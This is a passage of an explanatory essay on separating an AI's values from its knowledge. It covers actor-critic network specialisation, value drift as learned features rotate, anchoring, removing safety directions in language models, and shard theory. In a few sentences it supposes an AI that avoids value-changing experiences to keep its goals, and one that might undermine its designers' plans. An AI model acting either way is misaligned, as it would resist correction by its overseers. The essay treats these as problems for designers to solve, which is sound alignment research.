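A designer might try to limit this influence by giving facts and values separate networks. In many agents, the actor and critic share one network. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sharing saves computation and can improve the representation, but the actor and critic need different features. If the critic's errors dominate training, the shared features may become good for predicting reward but poor for choosing actions. If the actor dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and make training unstable.

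Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when the actor and critic have separate networks. They give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It can act well knowing only whether the part in front of it is good or defective, but to estimate value it also needs to know how many parts are left, since future reward depends on that. The researchers trained agents on Procgen, a set of video games with many levels, and estimated how much information each network carried compared with a shared one.

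| Information about | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The networks specialised, but not into one for facts and one for values. Compared with the shared network, the actor's network carried more information about future reward, and the critic's carried far more about how one moment leads to the next, which is a fact about the game. This doesn't directly test Byrnes's two-part picture, because both networks were trained on reward and neither was a pure world model.

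The separate critic also continued to influence which data the agent collected, because an actor learns from whether outcomes are better than the critic estimated, and this affects where the agent goes next. Garcin and colleagues found that some ways of training the critic improved its predictions but could keep the agent from finding the best behaviour. Separate networks use extra computation to keep the two sets of gradients from interfering, but the evidence the agent learns from still depends on the critic.

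Deliberate exploration deals with the evidence more directly. An agent that reserves 5% of a million observations for situations chosen at random from 1,000 kinds will see each kind about 50 times, however little it values them. But some of the situations may be dangerous or, like a mine in Minecraft, hard to reach without skill. A curiosity reward would make the agent seek out surprises on its own, but it would also add another motive, and Byrnes thinks curiosity makes misalignment worse.

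Freezing an AI's values could remove one reason for it to avoid new experiences. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes for fear of addiction, and calls this kind of choice "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI that cares about the distant future has a similar reason to avoid any experience that might change its values, but avoiding such experiences would leave gaps in its knowledge. If experience couldn't change its values, the AI could fill those gaps without that risk, but its designers would need some other way to correct any values they had got wrong.

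### A fixed value function reads moving features

Good evidence doesn't solve the next problem, which is that the value function reads the world model's features, and learning changes those features. Take a value function with two features:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If the weights are (1, 0) and a concept's activity is (1, 0), the concept's value is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Suppose further learning rotates every activity pattern by an angle θ. The concept moves to (cos θ, sin θ) and, with the weights unchanged, its value becomes cos θ. The value is 0.87 after a rotation of 30 degrees and 0 after 90 degrees.

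The agent may know exactly as much as before. A rotation preserves the distances between patterns, so the parts of the world model that read the features can rotate with them and make the same predictions. Prediction errors therefore won't correct the drift. The rotation also moves other concepts into the valued direction. A concept that started at (0, −1) was worth 0, but after a 90-degree rotation it is at (1, 0) and worth 1. The agent now pursues something it never valued before, even though its value function hasn't changed.

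Real features won't all rotate together, and some may hardly move. In the language models that Du and colleagues studied, post-training barely moved the direction for truth but greatly changed the one for refusal. A frozen value function would probably have kept working if it relied on the truth direction, but it would have failed if it relied on the refusal direction. However, post-training is meant to change what a model refuses, so ordinary factual learning might move the refusal direction much less.

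Freezing the features as well as the value function would stop the drift, but the frozen part of the network could no longer form new concepts. Anchoring is a compromise that lets features move and penalises them for it. Suppose the world model would predict best if a feature rotated by 90 degrees, and the designer adds a penalty of strength k:

total error = (θ − 90)² + kθ²

The total is smallest at θ = 90/(1 + k). With k = 1, the feature rotates by 45 degrees, the concept's value falls to 0.71, and 25% of the original prediction error remains. With k = 9, the feature rotates by only 9 degrees and the value stays at 0.99, but 81% of the prediction error remains.

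Anchoring only the directions that matter to the agent's values would restrict learning less. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether language models have such directions for safe behaviour. For each of five open models with up to about 7 billion parameters, they found the main directions of the weight change that safety training or general alignment training had produced. They then trained the model further on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, and removed the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. With a safety direction of (1, 0), for example, a change of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

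When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the safety directions, harmfulness and maths ability fell together, and maths ability fell faster than when they removed random directions. If the safety directions were specific to safety, removing them should have reduced harmfulness without affecting maths. In another test, the team kept only the part of a change that lay along the safety directions. Maths training then improved maths more, and harmful training increased harmfulness more, than when the team used random directions. They concluded that any training has a large effect along these directions.

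They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping patterns of activity. This can be consistent with Du's finding of a single direction that controls refusal, because a direction can separate two groups of patterns on average even if the groups share most of the same space. The result counts against methods that protect a value by blocking changes along a set of linear directions, though more complicated methods might still work. Refusing harmful requests is also a behaviour, which a model could keep while its values changed or lose while its values stayed the same.

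Another solution is to translate the value function whenever the features change. If the features rotate by 30 degrees, the designer can rotate the weights by 30 degrees too. They become (0.87, 0.50), and the concept's value is 0.87² + 0.50² = 1 again. For any linear change A that can be undone, the new weights are:

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

A designer could estimate A by showing the agent the same reference situations before and after learning. This takes extra time and storage. The situations should be chosen to fix the value of ends, such as eating, but not estimates like V(left tone), which should change when the food moves.

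Translation fails when old and new concepts no longer correspond. If learning merges two concepts, no set of weights can value them differently. If it splits one, the old weights don't determine the new ones. Suppose "pellet" was at (1, 0), and a third feature now puts nourishing pellets at (1, 0, 0.5) and sawdust pellets at (1, 0, −0.5). If the third feature has weight c, they are worth 1 + 0.5c and 1 − 0.5c, which average to the old value of 1 for any c. With c = 0, the rat values both kinds equally, and with c = 2, it values nourishing pellets at 2 and sawdust at 0. The rat would soon learn the right c by eating a few of each, but only if its values could update again.

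### Features that outlast an old reward

Designers sometimes want to change an agent's values and then hold them fixed. In Byrnes's plan, they would first train the AI as if only its abilities mattered, then raise the value of "human flourishing". By then, the AI's features might reflect the earlier rewards. If it had earned them by solving engineering problems, it might distinguish finely between alloys but only coarsely between kinds of unhappiness. Raising the value of human flourishing wouldn't make it better at telling kinds of unhappiness apart.

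Some of these features seem to last longer than others. The rats' pitch maps outlasted their training, but the mice's place maps changed once the mice stopped expecting reward. Attentional capture can last for months, though it may reflect only which stimuli get priority. If concepts form partly around values, as Byrnes proposes, old values could leave traces in them too. Someone who stopped disliking Scientology might still class it as something other than a religion, because nothing they saw would contradict that.

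Schaffner's artificial network adapted fully to its new goal only when its sensory stage could learn again. Continued learning can therefore remove old features that freezing would make permanent. A designer who freezes features to stop them drifting has to be confident that they are already good enough for the values the agent will have.

The alternative is to keep reward out of the features from the start, for example by blocking its gradients, as in one DreamerV3 test. Byrnes suggests that an AI might learn passively in its first stage of training, by prediction alone. This is meant to let the AI understand "human flourishing" before it is able and willing to undermine its designers' plans, but it would also limit reward's influence on the features. A model trained this way uses capacity on details that may be irrelevant to any later value, and the agent gets no practice at acting.

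### Values attached to concepts or built into circuits

All these methods assume that designers can find the value they want to fix. In Byrnes's account, value attaches to concepts in a learned model, such as the moon or human flourishing. *The shard theory of human values* (2022), by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, proposes a different account. A summary with the same title, published that year by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, describes values as influences on decisions, each activated by particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. When a friend smiles, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Enough repetitions build a "friendship" shard.

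Pope and Turner drew on Byrnes's picture of the brain, and they also think the brain learns a world model by prediction. They differ from Byrnes over what reward builds. In one of their examples, a baby that already grabs any juice it sees learns to turn around when it knows the juice is behind it. Reward strengthens the link from "the juice is behind me" to "turn around". That link combines a fact with a push to act, and the baby doesn't need a separate record of how good juice is.

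This makes values more robust in some ways and more fragile in others. Suppose ten links, each with a strength of 1, push an agent towards juice. If the feature that triggers one of them rotates by 90 degrees, the total push falls from 10 to 9, whereas a value function with a single weight would lose all of its push. But in a new situation that triggers none of the links, nothing would push the agent towards juice. A value attached to the concept "juice" would still apply there if the agent recognised juice. Designers who wanted to remove the value would also have to find all ten links.

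Some evidence supports both arrangements. Sharpe's rats seem to have worked out a cue's value from a model, whereas attentional capture that persists after the reward is devalued looks more like a stored link. Brains may well contain both. Shard theory is hard to test beyond this, because it doesn't yet explain in detail how a large number of small links combine into an agent that makes coherent plans. Turner has acknowledged this gap.

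### Which claim does the argument need?

Shard theory, in which the same circuits carry knowledge and motivation, relies on something like the mixing claim. The argument against a clean split between values and knowledge requires only that values refer to learned concepts and that those concepts change. A frozen value function could then go wrong as features drift, even if the world model had learned purely by prediction and no neuron carried both facts and values.

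The other two obstacles depend on the shaping claim. Values can bias the evidence just by influencing where the agent looks. Features can outlast an old reward only if that reward changed the features themselves, or at least the data that formed them. If the mixing claim is also true, repairs become harder because protecting a value interferes with knowledge, as Ponkshe's team found with safety and maths.

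None of this shows that values and knowledge are inseparable. Separate networks, anchoring, translation and planned exploration each solve part of the problem, but all have drawbacks. Concept splitting is the hardest case, because the old values don't determine the new ones. But this shows only that a learner sometimes needs further guidance about what to value, which its designers could supply for the split concept without changing its other values.
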